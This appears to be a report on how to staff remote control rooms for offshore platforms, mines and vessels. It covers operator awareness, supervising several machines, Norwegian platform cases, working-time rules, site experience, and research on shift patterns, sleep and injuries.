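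Others thought they could see more from land. Offshore, the people who took measurements from the well usually worked in a unit with no window. On land they had the same data plus cameras on the drill floor, and one of them thought this gave a better view. So what someone loses by moving depends on where they worked before. The imaginary gas-plant operator already works from screens offshore, and would probably lose less than a loader driver does. She would mainly miss being able to walk out to a noisy separator and hearing from colleagues at dinner that it has been noisy all week.

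Managers on land also benefited, because they could call the centre at any hour for news of the well. One said this made him feel much more a part of the operation. People who had never been on the rig during drilling became more aware of the operation, but some of those who had moved ashore felt they had lost touch with the rig.

The survey asked people to sort 76 statements by how strongly they agreed. Of the 33 who took part before drilling, 15 were believers, most of them based on land. Nine were critics, mostly from the platform or the new centre, and four were enthusiasts. The critics strongly agreed that people lose their feeling for the rig when they only watch a screen. By the end of the project, that statement no longer distinguished them from the other groups.

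The number of offshore staff in the survey had fallen from 15 to 6, so the result may look reassuring partly because some of the doubters dropped out. The survey also recorded opinions about awareness but did not check what anyone noticed. Cameras and data links have improved since 2005, so complaints about the picture may be more outdated than complaints about isolation.

### Watching several machines or several sites

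Companies usually build remote rooms so that one person can watch several machines. Man and Persson note that operators in remote centres for electric car ferries may have to supervise several vessels at once. But an operator who looks closely at one machine stops looking at the others.

The NSW Resources Regulator's *Causal investigation collision between semi autonomous dozer and excavator* describes a 2019 collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The investigation team included the mine's owner and worker representatives. A trainee, under instruction, was supervising three bulldozers from a remote station. The screen showed four camera views of whichever dozer the trainee selected and two smaller ones for each of the others. While the trainee was looking for a fault on one dozer, another reversed into an excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways. The dozer continued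 towards its programmed position and stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that the display contained the necessary information, but not in a form that a busy supervisor was likely to notice.

The excavator operator, who was on site, was also mistaken. The Newcastle Herald's *Reversing unmanned dozer and blind manned excavator in Wilpinjong coal mine crash* reports that he thought all the dozers had moved elsewhere during his break. After the crash, he could not reach the control room because the radio channel was busy. He could hear and feel the site around him, but he did not know where the dozers were working. This was a handover problem, even though he had been away only for a break.

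Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated ships. Each had to step in twice, first when the automation detected a problem and handed over control, and then when they had to detect the problem themselves. People performed worse with three vessels than with one, with 20 seconds to act than with 60, and without decision-support software. The length of monitoring beforehand, either five or thirty minutes, affected their boredom but made only a minor difference to performance. Thirty minutes is a small part of a 12-hour shift, so this result is weak evidence of how operators perform at the end of a night shift.

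Road vehicles show a similar pattern, on weaker evidence. In a simulator study, 15 employees of the truck maker Scania each supervised ten driverless trucks in a session of about an hour and a half. Participants thought ten trucks were manageable if nothing else was going on, but worried about several needing help at once. Several people missed alarms. Roadworks that slowed the trucks without triggering an alert were harder to diagnose than problems for which the system suggested an answer. Most participants worked in developing automated or remotely operated vehicles, and they had only about 15 minutes of instruction and practice. Differences in self-rated workload between events were not statistically significant. The study can help find weak points in a display, but it does not establish how many trucks one person can supervise.

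Companies have settled by trial on limits to how many machines one operator handles. One person can control four loaders at Northparkes, but crews found this too tiring and judged three to be best. At another mine, an operator supervises up to four bulldozers, after starting with two in training. These limits probably depend on how often each machine needs help, so neither would carry over to a different plant.

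Machines on one site share the same weather, roads and crew, so an operator who hears that it is raining knows this for every truck. An operator supervising several sites has to keep track of each site's weather, crew and maintenance plans without mixing them up. One of the drilling centres supported up to nine rigs, and the researchers doubted that its staff would feel as responsible for each rig as a team with only one would. None of this research compared supervising several sites with supervising several machines on one site, so it is an inference that several sites are harder to supervise.

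The more sites an operator supervises, the more likely it is that another will need her while she is busy with one. Suppose, for illustration, that each site needs her full attention 5 per cent of the time, at random and independently of the others. With three sites, the chance that at least one of the other two needs her while she is busy is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. With six sites, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A network failure that hit every site together would make such clashes more likely.

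### Better data, more colleagues and less fatigue

An operator in a remote room can also be better informed than she would be on site. She can compare machines, call up past readings and ask a specialist down the corridor. One manager on the Andrew project described tool failures that experts on land helped to resolve. He thought the experts would have needed two or three days just to see the data without the centre.

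The best figure in favour of automation comes from BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the rate of haul-truck incidents there fell by more than 90 per cent over the four years spanning the introduction of driverless trucks. This fall reflects taking drivers out of the trucks, and does not show that a controller in a distant city knows more than one at the mine.

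Operators might also be less tired in a remote room because they are away from heat, dust and vibration. Some drilling centres ran eight-hour shifts, and staff there said they could lead a fairly normal life. But staff at the Andrew centre worked 12-hour shifts, then travelled home and cooked for themselves, which they had not had to do offshore. One complained of being stuck at the desk even at mealtimes.

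Research on mine controllers, who direct fleets of trucks, gives more reason for doubt. *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) draws on observations of seven control rooms at four companies in Australia over six years, and on informal interviews with more than 100 people. Chirgwin also worked as a controller for five months. In on-site rooms, controllers quite often went up to six hours without a break, and several fell asleep at their desks. Breaks seemed to be better at one centre in a city, but most crews there appeared short of staff, and many controllers who had previously lived a few minutes from the control room now travelled for more than half an hour each way. She concluded that moving to a city appeared to bring controllers little benefit.

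Chirgwin was working for the mines she observed, which gave her access few outsiders would get but makes her a less independent witness. Her count of responsibilities is more reliable. Of 232 control-room tasks, the controller was responsible for 52, and no other role was responsible for more than 17. Controllers who had run both kinds of fleet told her that automation had increased their workload. Extra screens are of little use to controllers who have no time to look at them, so moving the room to a city without adding staff is unlikely to improve their awareness.

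### What moving between the two might add and cost

Automated longwall coal mines, where a machine cuts a long coal face in passes, have moved two of the crew's jobs to a control room on the surface. Miners take turns at these jobs and work underground on other shifts. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think this rotation shares out the sedentary, mentally demanding work and preserves knowledge of conditions underground. They do not report a comparison with crews whose members stay in one place.

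Site experience probably improves the second level of awareness. An operator who has driven a ramp knows what a slight drop in speed on it usually means. She also knows the people at the other end of the radio, which should help with the isolation that the loader operators described. Senior controllers and supervisors told Chirgwin that mining experience helped people settle into the role. But when Veitch and colleagues compared navigators with video gamers, neither group did better overall at stepping in. Site experience may matter less for stepping in quickly in a simulator than for working out why a real machine is behaving oddly, but nobody has tested that.

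Local knowledge also goes out of date at different speeds. The layout of a mine may stay much the same for months, while a road can go from dry to slippery in minutes. A recent spell on site should therefore keep helping an operator interpret what she sees remotely for some time, but it will not show her the road's current condition. It could mislead her if she remembers the road as dry and gives less weight to a warning on the screen. Both effects are inferences, and how to divide time between the site and the remote room depends partly on which is larger.

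The main problem is likely to be confusion between two sets of controls. Some remote drilling stations copy the controls in the cab, but one replaces them with a video-game controller whose buttons and sticks do different things in each of three modes. Pushing up raises the jacks in one mode, while pushing down raises the mast in another. An operator who alternates between this controller and a cab has to keep two sets of habits separate, and she is most likely to use the wrong one when she is in a hurry.

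People confuse modes even on a single machine. In one of the Western Australian incidents, a driver who was calibrating an autonomous truck apparently switched it to manual by accident, and 15 seconds later it ran up a bank of earth beside the road. The Scania participants found it natural to switch between a monitoring desk and a driving desk, but the desks stood side by side and were used for different jobs. Someone who alternates between a cab and a control room does the same job with different controls, and may return to either place after weeks away.

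## Dividing an operator's time between the site and the remote room

A company that runs a plant from a remote control room can staff the room in four main ways. Operators can work there permanently, work there but visit the site a few times a year, or alternate full tours on site and in the room. In the fourth arrangement, the site crew keeps enough control-room skill to take over when the remote room cannot do the job.

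The table shows 14 shift handovers a week at the remote desk for operators who alternate tours, assuming they work 12-hour shifts on the 2-4 rota in both places. It shows 19 for other remote staff, assuming they work eight-hour shifts on weekdays and 12-hour shifts at weekends. The remaining entries are inferences, because none of the research below compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Local knowledge | Practice | Travel | Fatigue | Handovers |
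|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent remote staff | Fades, or never forms | All at the remote desk | Daily commute | Shorter shifts, but still nights | 19 a week |
| Remote staff who visit | Renewed a few times a year | Mostly at the desk | Commute plus a few trips | Long days during visits | 19 a week, plus a briefing around each visit |
| Staff who alternate full tours | Renewed every few months | Split between two places | A trip for every site tour | Long days in both places | 14 a week, plus a crew change at both places |
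| Site staff who take over when needed | Strongest | Little at the controls | Normal offshore travel | May take control after a day's work outside | Few, but often unplanned |

Alternating full tours between the site and the remote room creates long gaps in practice at each place. An operator who finishes a tour on site has four weeks off, two weeks in the remote room and another four weeks off before she returns to the site. She is therefore away from each place for ten weeks at a time, although she is never off work for more than four. Site staff in the fourth arrangement get little practice, the problem Bainbridge described, because they take control mainly when something has failed.

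### Valemon

Valemon is a gas and condensate platform in the North Sea. In November 2017 its owner, Statoil (now Equinor), celebrated the opening of a control room for it at Sandsli in Bergen, according to Equinor's *Norway's first platform to be remotely-operated from land* (2017). People were to be on board for two weeks in every six, and the platform's own control room would be staffed during those weeks.

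Statoil planned for each shift of Valemon's remote operators to spend at least one period a year offshore, to keep up its knowledge of the platform and to build the team. Petroleumstilsynet's *Rapport etter tilsyn med kontrollromløsningen for Valemon* (2015), an audit report by the regulator now called Havtil, describes this plan and says the rota would have seven shifts so that one could always be spared for the platform. *Remote operation of Valemon* (Gjertsen, 2016), a set of Statoil slides, gives the same plan, with two operators at Sandsli day and night.

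A six-week cycle gives 8.7 staffed periods a year, or 1.2 for each of the seven shifts. If operators stay for the whole two weeks of each period, they spend about 17 days a year on the platform.

Both documents predate the opening, so they show what Statoil intended, not what Equinor does now. Gjertsen listed the tension between slow rotation and familiarity as an open issue, and wondered whether the work at Sandsli would be tedious. The regulator, Petroleumstilsynet, commented in *Rapport etter tilsyn med kontrollromløsningen for Valemon* (2017) that it could be hard to ensure that control-room staff on land knew enough about Valemon. At the time, Statoil was cutting back or ending similar rotation for its technical specialists. Four unions argued that moving the control-room function to land was unsafe.

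Gjertsen describes Valemon as a simple, highly automated plant that shuts itself down if it loses contact with Sandsli. It does not depend on site staff to take over, and for four weeks in six nobody would be on board to do so. A company can do without the fourth arrangement only if its plant can fail safely in this way.

### Ivar Aasen and Martin Linge

Aker BP built the Ivar Aasen platform with two identical control rooms, one on board and one in Trondheim. In *Ivar Aasen now operated from Trondheim*, the company claims to be the first on the Norwegian shelf to run a staffed platform from land. About 70 people worked on board in 2018, including four control-room operators.

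Havtil's *Rapport etter tilsyn med kontrollromløysinga for Ivar Aasen* (2018) describes how Aker BP planned to divide operators' time. New recruits would work an offshore rota during training to learn the plant, then move to Trondheim and make three or four week-long trips offshore each year (21 to 28 days in total). The former offshore operators would stay on the platform as field operators, who work out on the plant. They would rotate slowly through the Trondheim room to keep the skills they would need to take control if the link to land failed.

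The plan therefore combines the second and fourth arrangements, with exchanges in both directions, and nobody alternates full tours equally. A notable gap is that the audit report gives the number of trips for the Trondheim operators but not for the field operators, even though the field operators would have to take over at short notice without regular practice.

Aker BP planned to introduce the change in steps. At first, the operators in Trondheim would have control during a 12-hour day shift and hand it back to the platform every night, until every shift had taken part. Both crews would have practised transferring control twice a day. Once Trondheim had control round the clock, those transfers would become rare.

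Visits cannot fully replace a shared workplace. According to Aker BP's figures, 40 to 50 per cent of control-room communication had been face to face. The company also warned in its project report that people offshore and in Trondheim would find it hard to feel like one team when they worked different shifts, and that the new pattern would bring more handovers.

The two rooms also differed slightly in what an operator could do there. In the 2018 plan, if the programmable part of the emergency shutdown system failed, one way of making the platform safe worked only from the room on board. Havtil treated this as a breach of the rules. An operator who moves between the rooms may easily forget such a difference, because the desks otherwise look the same.

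Martin Linge is the third Norwegian case. Total, which operated the field before Statoil bought it, planned a staffed platform controlled from land, with an unstaffed control room on board. Havtil described this arrangement in 2014 as new to the Norwegian shelf. The regulator's account covers the design of the control room but doesn't give a rota, so it doesn't show whether the operators alternate between land and platform, as the Valemon and Ivar Aasen crews were meant to.

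### Working under two sets of rules

In Norway, an operator who works in both places also moves between two sets of working-time rules. Offshore Norge's Guideline 107, *Anbefalte retningslinjer for arbeid i operasjonssenter på land* (2025), recommends ordinary five-shift work in onshore operations centres and advises against using the 2-4 rota on land. The employers' association first issued the guideline in 2002 and revised it in March 2025.

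The normal limit on a working day is nine hours on land and 12 offshore. The Labour Inspection Authority can permit longer days on land, but that is not enough for a 2-4 rota. The law also requires 35 unbroken hours off in every seven days, which nobody gets during a two-week tour of 12-hour days. To run such tours on land, the company needs an agreement with a union that is legally entitled to make exceptions.

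Full-time shift workers average 33.6 hours a week under both the onshore and offshore agreements. A 2-4 rota comes to 1,460 hours a year, which is 122 hours short of that average, so a full year on land is 1,582 hours. In 2006, offshore companies stopped deducting pay for the difference. On land, Offshore Norge wants the operator either to work the missing hours or to accept a part-time post with 7.71 per cent less pay.

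Offshore pay terms don't apply on land either, because the offshore agreements cover only work on fixed installations. An operator who alternates full tours would therefore have a different daily limit, rest rules and pay terms every time she changed rooms. The guideline has no formula for someone who divides the year equally. A few short offshore trips are much simpler to arrange, since the operator can have an ordinary onshore contract and work offshore hours only while she is away.

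Offshore Norge represents employers, who save money when onshore staff aren't paid offshore rates, so its position on pay is partly a bargaining position. Unions and companies have agreed on other arrangements. Havtil's *Oppfølging av bore- og brønnservice operasjonssenter på land* (2018), based on the regulator's visits to four drilling and well-service contractors, found that some onshore centres worked 12-hour shifts for 14 days under agreements with the unions. Others used eight-hour shifts on weekdays and 12-hour shifts at weekends. The contractors reported problems with handovers when the centre and the installation kept different shifts. Matching the shifts would help, but would bring back the long tours that the guideline discourages.

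Such an agreement may also be short-lived. Offshore Norge recommends that either side be able to end it with one to three months' notice, so a company that builds its whole staffing plan around alternating tours could have to replace that plan within three months.

The guideline includes a sample five-person rota with ten-hour weekend shifts. Each person works 20 shifts in five weeks and gets two breaks of just over seven days, so nobody is away for a month. The drawback is that once in each cycle, someone works from midnight to ten on Saturday morning and returns at eight that evening. The rota also has 20 handovers a week.

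### Underwater vehicle pilots who move ashore

Underwater vehicle work shows what a company may lose if its remote staff stop going to sea. For a study of this work commissioned by Havtil, Thieme and colleagues interviewed 24 people from nine oil companies and suppliers. The companies chose the participants, few of whom were pilots, so much of what the study reports about pilots' competence comes from managers and engineers.

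On a ship, the inspector usually sits beside the two pilots and points at whatever needs a closer look. If he is on land and the video link is poor, he may have to wait for the recording, and the vehicle will have left by then. The pilots then have to spot possible damage themselves, and fly more slowly and closer to it. They may therefore need more inspection skill when the inspector works from land.

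Pilots on ships also often maintain the vehicle and change its tools. In most of the newer designs, such as vehicles kept in a garage on the seabed, no technician is nearby. A pilot who works only on land will probably get less of this practice, though the study did not measure it. Several people complained that staff without offshore experience do not always understand the physical conditions there or the possible consequences of their decisions.

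The participants disagreed about schedules. Many preferred working on land, where staff go home each day and the company can call in a substitute for someone who is ill. But working on a ship had the advantage of shielding people from family worries and keeping colleagues available after the shift. Specialists who come in only for the days they are needed should be better rested, but Thieme and colleagues point out that they may have less time to get to know the equipment.

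Splitting a team between ship and land can be harder than moving all of it. If two vehicles are piloted from the ship and a third from land, the two crews on board can talk across the room, while the third pilot depends on the link. Strict rules for communication may help. One oil company already requires its contractors to control at least one vehicle from land, so split teams are likely to become more common.

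Most participants thought that roles would stay much the same wherever people worked. The researchers were less sure, because land and sea would have more points of contact and responsibilities could become unclear. The study included so few pilots that it offers little evidence for either view from the people who do the work.

### One room for several platforms

A remote room saves more money if its operators run several platforms. Hepsø (2018), in *MultiKon*, a presentation of a Statoil research project, ties the business case for remote operation to the number of platforms one room can control safely. Hepsø asks how operators can keep an overview of platforms in different states, whether they might confuse one platform with another under pressure, and when they should hand control to an offshore crew.

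Hepsø treats similarity between platforms as important. If the platforms have the same alarms, screen symbols and equipment, an operator can use much of what she knows about one on the next, although very similar platforms may be easier to mix up. If they differ, she needs separate knowledge of each.

The project sketched three kinds of display. One has a separate set of screens for each platform, and another combines them all. The third groups platforms by their condition, so that one operator watches those running normally while another concentrates on one in trouble. This protects the operator handling the problem from distraction, but it needs a second person on duty and a handover inside the room each time a platform changes group. The presentation sets out questions and ideas and does not report test results.

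More platforms also make site visits harder to fit in. At the lower figure planned for Ivar Aasen, three week-long trips a year, an operator who ran three platforms would need nine weeks a year to visit each as often. She would probably visit each one less, or specialise in one and rely on colleagues for the others. Specialising preserves deeper knowledge, but the rota must then include the right specialist, on duty or at least on call.

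Aker BP's Yggdrasil development will test these limits because two operators in a room on land will eventually run all three of its platforms and several subsea fields. Only one platform will have a permanent crew at first, and the company hopes to later leave it empty for four weeks in six. According to Havtil, a 2025 workload analysis found that the operators could face conflicting tasks and identified high workload as a risk, even assuming that digital tools still under development would work as intended. The control system will have about 1,800 automated sequences. Aker BP had tested individual sequences in a simulator, but not how operators cope when several run at once.

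Air traffic control faces the same problem. Human Factors in Control's *Practical experiences and best practice in human factors across various sectors* (2025) describes a meeting of specialists in Stavanger where some participants questioned how one person could run three or more airports, since several aircraft might need to land at once. Their best answer was to call a supervisor. That works only if the supervisor is free and up to date, so a company that plans to rely on one has to staff the post.

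The drilling and well-service contractors were also still debating how many operations one person could follow, and practice depended on whether that person was monitoring a well or only giving support. This distinction is sensible because a specialist who answers questions can make a second caller wait, but someone watching for signs of danger cannot delay attending to a second well.

### Whether a remote operator needs site experience

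Some of the specialists in Stavanger thought remote operators should have worked in real operations, such as on a ship or at an airport. One group argued that people who have never been offshore find it hard to imagine, from an office on land, what a failure means for those on board, and suggested that training could cover this. Others noted that simulators are often designed for trainees who have already worked in the field, so newcomers may get less out of them.

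The four contractors disagreed about how much offshore experience someone needs before joining an onshore centre, and set different entry requirements. But all four worried about how new engineers and apprentices would get enough experience as more jobs moved onshore. Good results from today's centres may depend heavily on staff who first spent years offshore. If so, the next generation may not manage as well, which also worried Bainbridge.

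Less evidence points the other way, but it is a reason not to require long service. Veitch and colleagues compared navigators with gamers and found that the two groups performed about equally well overall at stepping in. Hepsø left it open whether someone who had never been on a platform could solve complex problems there, and asked when such an operator would need an expert's help. If an expert is always available, the company may be able to accept less experienced operators in the remote room.

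Regulators have not settled the question for shipping. In June 2025, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency published its *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework*, a proposed path for training and certifying people who keep watch over autonomous ships from a remote post. It aims for a standard level of competence and experience, but because it is voluntary, it cannot oblige employers to require time at sea. The agency intends to revise the scheme after trials, and existing guidance still applies in the meantime. The scheme is also generic, so a certificate would not show that someone knows a particular vessel.

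Part of the disagreement arises because people use "site experience" to mean two different things. Years at sea or offshore may give an operator a sense of danger and an idea of what the crew can do in bad weather. Time at one plant teaches her where the valves are, which instruments tend to give misleading readings and whom to call. A veteran from another platform lacks this second kind of experience, which a newcomer may gain from three visits a year. For fault diagnosis, knowledge of the particular plant probably matters more. It is also easier to provide, because a company can schedule visits but cannot give a recruit ten years offshore. A company could reasonably require time at the plant before anyone works alone at the remote desk, and treat earlier service elsewhere as an advantage.

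### A choice for twelve operators

Suppose the imaginary gas plant has two round-the-clock posts, one at a remote desk and one on the platform for a field operator who can take over the controls. The company has 12 operators. It could base seven on land and five on the platform, with each land operator making three week-long visits a year to the platform as a field operator. Or all 12 could work the 2-4 rota, alternating between tours on the platform and at the desk.

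The first option needs a seven-week cycle. The land operators spend five weeks on Offshore Norge's sample rota and have two weeks free for visits, training and holidays. Each works a seventh of the year's 8,760 hours at the desk, or 1,251 hours. The visits add 21 twelve-hour days, or 252 hours, for a total of 1,503. A full-time year is 1,582 hours, which leaves 79 for training. The desk needs 5.5 full-time operators without visits and 6.6 with them, so the visits require about one extra post.

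The company gets some of that back because the visitors fill 147 of the 730 field-operator shifts a year. The five operators based on the platform can fill up to 608, which leaves at most 25 shifts to spare.

The table compares the land operators in the first arrangement with all 12 in the second. It counts every working hour equally and leaves out travel, sickness and overtime. As before, the plant needs six manual takeovers a year at random times, and the person at the remote desk handles them.

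| In a year | Land operators who visit | Operators who alternate full tours |
|---|---|---|
| Site days per operator | 21 | 61 |
| Desk hours per operator | 1,251 | 730 |
| Breaks per operator | About 15, mostly of just over a week | 8.7, of four weeks |
| Usual gap between spells on site | About 16 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Longest usual gap between spells at the desk | 2 to 3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Expected takeovers per operator | 0.86 | 0.5 |
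| Operators with no takeover | 42% | 61% |
| Shift handovers at the remote desk | 1,043 | 730 |
| Moves between site and desk, whole team | 42 | 104 |

Alternating full tours gives each operator nearly three times as many site days and cuts shift handovers at the desk by 30 per cent. But it more than doubles the number of moves between the site and the desk, and each operator returns to the desk after ten weeks away. Since 12 people share the desk instead of seven, each also gets fewer takeovers to learn from.

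For this plant, the first arrangement looks better because the hardest work happens at the remote desk. Its weakness is that the five platform operators never sit at that desk, though they would have to take control if the link failed. The visitors' shifts free each platform operator for about 60 hours a year, enough for one working week in the remote room. That is very little practice for an emergency, so they would also need exercises in the platform's own control room.

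The balance would change if the platform often took control, for example during frequent well work, or if its equipment changed every few months. All 12 operators would then need to be good at both jobs, and the extra site days might justify the longer gaps. The company would still need a union agreement for the two-week tours on land, and a plan in case either side ended it.

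## Choosing the length of the tour and the pattern of day and night shifts

Whoever draws up the rota has to decide how long each tour lasts and whether operators switch between nights and days partway through it. Researchers have studied both questions on North Sea platforms since the 1990s, mostly by measuring sleep, alertness, reaction time and injuries. These measures indicate how tired people get but seldom show whether an operator can still diagnose a fault or take over from the automation, so they are only a partial guide to scheduling supervisors.

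### How night work affects alertness

Alertness during a shift depends on how long someone has been awake and on their body clock. *Shift-working offshore* (Miles, 2001) describes a model of this that defence researchers built for HSE, where Miles worked. Based on time awake alone, alertness peaks soon after waking and then falls steadily. The body clock's effect rises through the day and peaks in the late afternoon, which offsets much of that fall for a day worker. For someone new to nights, both effects reduce alertness as the shift goes on, so they may start as alert as a day worker but finish far less alert.

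This is a particular problem in a control room. Miles warns that people find it very hard to keep watching a control panel for 12 hours, and that tired people get worse at noticing their own errors.

The body clock can adjust to night work. Researchers at the University of Surrey tracked this adjustment in offshore workers by measuring a breakdown product of melatonin, a hormone that helps bring on sleep, in their urine. According to Miles, the body clocks of people on an 18:00 to 06:00 shift moved by about 1.5 hours a day. At that rate, a full 12-hour reversal would take eight days. In practice he expects the clock to move by six to eight hours, which takes four or five days and brings performance close to its daytime level.

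A later systematic review gives a similar figure. Parkes (2012), in *Shift schedules on North Sea oil/gas installations*, retrieved 53 studies and included the 24 that met her criteria. She found that sleep, alertness and performance stay fairly steady over a tour of day shifts. They suffer during the first night shifts, but people adapt fully within five to six days. Readjusting to day shifts takes longer and varies widely from person to person, and attempts to speed it up have helped only modestly. Parkes also wrote HSE's longer review of offshore working time, which adds research from onshore jobs and interviews with health and safety specialists.

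Light is the main influence on how the body clock shifts. People offshore can go from work to a dark cabin without driving home in the morning sun. Miles reports that on one new production vessel, black rubbish bags covered every cabin window so the night crew could sleep. Brighter light at work can help too. When researchers moderately raised the light level for night workers in nuclear control rooms, the workers' performance, mood and daytime sleep improved, although they did not welcome being more alert at night.

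Very few night workers on land adjust in this way. Parkes (2001), in *Psychosocial aspects of work and health in the North Sea oil and gas industry*, reports that shift workers at onshore plants slept an average of 5.7 hours when on nights, compared with 6.6 hours offshore. If a company copies a 14-night tour from a platform to a city control room, its operators could therefore be tired for the whole fortnight. Short runs of nights, as on the five-shift rosters common on land, probably suit people who go home each morning. The results below apply mainly to people who sleep where they work.

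### Changing shifts in the middle of a tour

Offshore crews have worked three main patterns on a two-week tour. Some work seven night shifts and then seven day shifts, and some do the reverse. Others keep to one shift for the whole tour, working 14 day shifts on one tour and 14 night shifts on the next.

Parkes and her colleagues compared these patterns among 95 people, most of them production workers, on four platforms. Participants used hand-held computers to take reaction-time tests and report on their sleep and alertness. They took the tests at the start, middle and end of each of nine shifts spread over the tour.

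Reaction time stayed fairly steady among people who worked 14 days, and among those who worked 14 nights once they had adapted. It rose sharply after a mid-tour change. Miles reports that, in the first two shifts after the change, people who went from days to nights were 10.7 per cent slower than people who had not changed, and those who went from nights to days were 5.2 per cent slower. People who changed also had more lapses, defined as responses that took over a second.

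The 10.7 per cent figure is too high an estimate of how much changing shifts slows people, because it compares people on their first nights with people still working days. Everyone who works nights has to get through the first few, and someone on a 14-night tour does so at the start. The 5.2 per cent figure is a better guide, since people who had moved to the supposedly easier shift were still slower than adapted night workers. A 5 per cent delay hardly matters to an operator who has minutes to find a fault. The lapses are more worrying for someone watching a screen, but the tests did not include diagnosis.

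*Effect of shift schedule on offshore shift workers' circadian rhythms and health* (Gibbs, Hampton and colleagues, 2004) reports a University of Surrey study that also compared shift patterns. According to Personnel Today's *Shift workers face higher risk of serious health problems*, 45 men took part. The researchers calculated how many hours each man's body clock was from its ideal setting for his shift, and added up the daily figures. The table shows their totals beside Parkes's estimates of how much less people slept over a two-week tour than they would have at home.

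| Pattern | Sleep lost over the tour (hours) | Body-clock mismatch, added up (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven nights, then seven days | 20.3 | 61.7 |
| Seven days, then seven nights | 17.7 | 26.2 |
| 14 nights | 16.4 | 31.5 |
| 14 days | 12.6 | 13.9 |
| 14 days and 14 nights on alternate tours (average) | 14.5 | 22.7 |

Seven nights followed by seven days ranks last on both measures. Most of the men on that pattern adapted to nights in the first week but did not adapt back to days in the second, so they were not adapted to their shift for much of the tour. Working the same shift for the whole tour ranks best, provided that tours of nights alternate with tours of days. For a single tour, seven days followed by seven nights has less mismatch than 14 nights, but only because it contains fewer nights.

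According to HSE's summary of the project, researchers studying seven nights followed by seven days measured hormonal and metabolic markers of heart-disease risk after meals on night shifts. Personnel Today reported that this schedule led to more heart disease and diabetes, but the study was not designed to show that, because the researchers did not count cases of illness.

Workers liked best the pattern that led to the worst performance. Parkes found that 87 per cent of those on seven nights and seven days preferred that pattern, but only 42 per cent of those who alternated whole tours preferred theirs. People wanted to readjust to days before they went home. A fortnight of nights moves that adjustment into their leave, and they may have to drive home at the worst time. Miles replied that the poor performance had been there all along. Workers who have done seven nights have already made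 about 90 per cent of the adjustment to nights, and he noted that nobody had complained about the second week until the tiredness began to affect life at home. The objection about driving still stands, so a company that moves to 14 nights should arrange transport or a bed for the first day ashore.

The choice also affects handovers. People who stay on one shift exchange handovers with the same team for the whole fortnight, which Parkes thought improved handovers and coordination. Crews who switch between days and nights mid-tour work with one team in the first week and another in the second. However, only one team leaves each week under this pattern, so the platform always has people on board who know what has happened recently. A company can keep some of that advantage with fixed shifts by replacing the day and night crews in different weeks.

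### Sleep over a full two-week rotation

People sleep less on tour even when they work no night shifts. *Examining courses of sleep quality and sleepiness* (Riethmeister and colleagues, 2018) followed 42 men who worked only day shifts on a 2/2 rota on four Dutch platforms, from the week before the tour, through the two weeks offshore, to the end of the week after. The men wore wrist monitors that estimated their sleep from movement, kept a sleep diary, and rated their sleepiness every morning and evening on a nine-point scale.

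The workers slept 45 to 50 minutes less a night offshore than at home. Over 14 nights that adds up to about 11 hours, close to Parkes's estimate of 12.6 hours for day shifts. Evening sleepiness rose by 0.06 points a day, or about 0.8 points between the first evening and the last. Morning sleepiness was higher offshore than at home but did not rise during the tour.

The rise is small, and the average scores were fairly low, so it does not seriously conflict with Parkes's finding that day-shift tours are stable. But it suggests that trouble would show first at the end of a shift late in the tour. The sample was small, and the researchers did not test how well the men did their jobs. The oil company Shell was among the funders and employed one of the researchers.

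Evening sleepiness was highest in the week after the tour, then fell. Part of a two-week break is therefore spent recovering, and a company that shortens leave so that operators resume practice sooner may bring them back while they are still tired.

Workers evidently lose sleep during tours in mining as well as on offshore platforms. Riethmeister and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Ferguson and colleagues in which Australian miners living on site for two weeks slept significantly less than they did on leave, whether they worked days or nights. However, heat, dust and long drives may affect miners differently from offshore crews.

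### Injuries and well incidents

Parkes and a colleague analysed 2,602 offshore injuries in HSE's records. They could not calculate ordinary accident rates because they did not know how many people were at work on each day of a tour or at each hour. They instead compared the number of deaths and serious injuries with the number of lesser injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days, using the lesser injuries as a rough measure of how many people were exposed.

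A larger share of injuries were serious on night shifts than on day shifts, whatever the day of the tour. The share was also about one and a half times as high when people worked beyond 12 hours. Between midnight and two in the morning, 55 per cent of injuries were serious, roughly twice the overall share. Some crews change shifts at midnight, so handover, as well as tiredness, may have contributed.

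The ratio also rose markedly after the fourteenth day of a tour, and Miles put the increase in the risk of serious injury in the third week at more than 40 per cent. That figure should be treated with caution because relatively few people stayed offshore so long, and some presumably stayed because a job was overrunning. If people near the end of a long tour also reported fewer lesser injuries, the ratio would rise without any extra danger. If tiredness raised serious and lesser injuries by the same proportion, the ratio would stay the same even though the danger had increased.

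Most of these injuries happened to people handling loads, using machinery or losing their footing. Miles also describes "kicks", which are closer to supervisory work. A kick is an unplanned flow of fluid from the rock into a well, and drilling crews have to notice it early and bring it under control. In an analysis of 16 kicks, eight happened on the day before or the day after a crew change. If crews changed once a fortnight, about two of the 16 would fall on those days by chance. If part of the crew changed every week, between four and five would, and eight would be much less surprising. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they are a reason to count crew changes as a risk as well as a transport cost.

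### The dispute over three-week tours

Part of the case for longer tours was that they need fewer crew changes. Parkes studied three-week tours in the 1990s, when companies were already suggesting that they would be safer and cheaper. Among 1,130 people with equal time on and off, those on three-week tours were significantly less satisfied with their rota. In a small pilot, 55 day workers kept diaries of their sleep and mood. Alertness tended to fall from week to week, but the diaries gave no clear evidence of harm in the third week. Each worker kept a diary for only one week, so the pilot compared different people instead of following the same ones through the tour.

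UK contractors introduced 3/3 on a large scale in June 2015, after the oil price fell. The Offshore Contractors' Association, which represents the employers, later commissioned a study with the trade unions and the conciliation service Acas. *Review of 3 and 3 Rotation in Operation* (Gibbons-Wood, Stevenson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of the workforce that received 2,438 replies, a response rate of 40 per cent. By then, 56 per cent of respondents worked 3/3 and 22 per cent worked 2/2.

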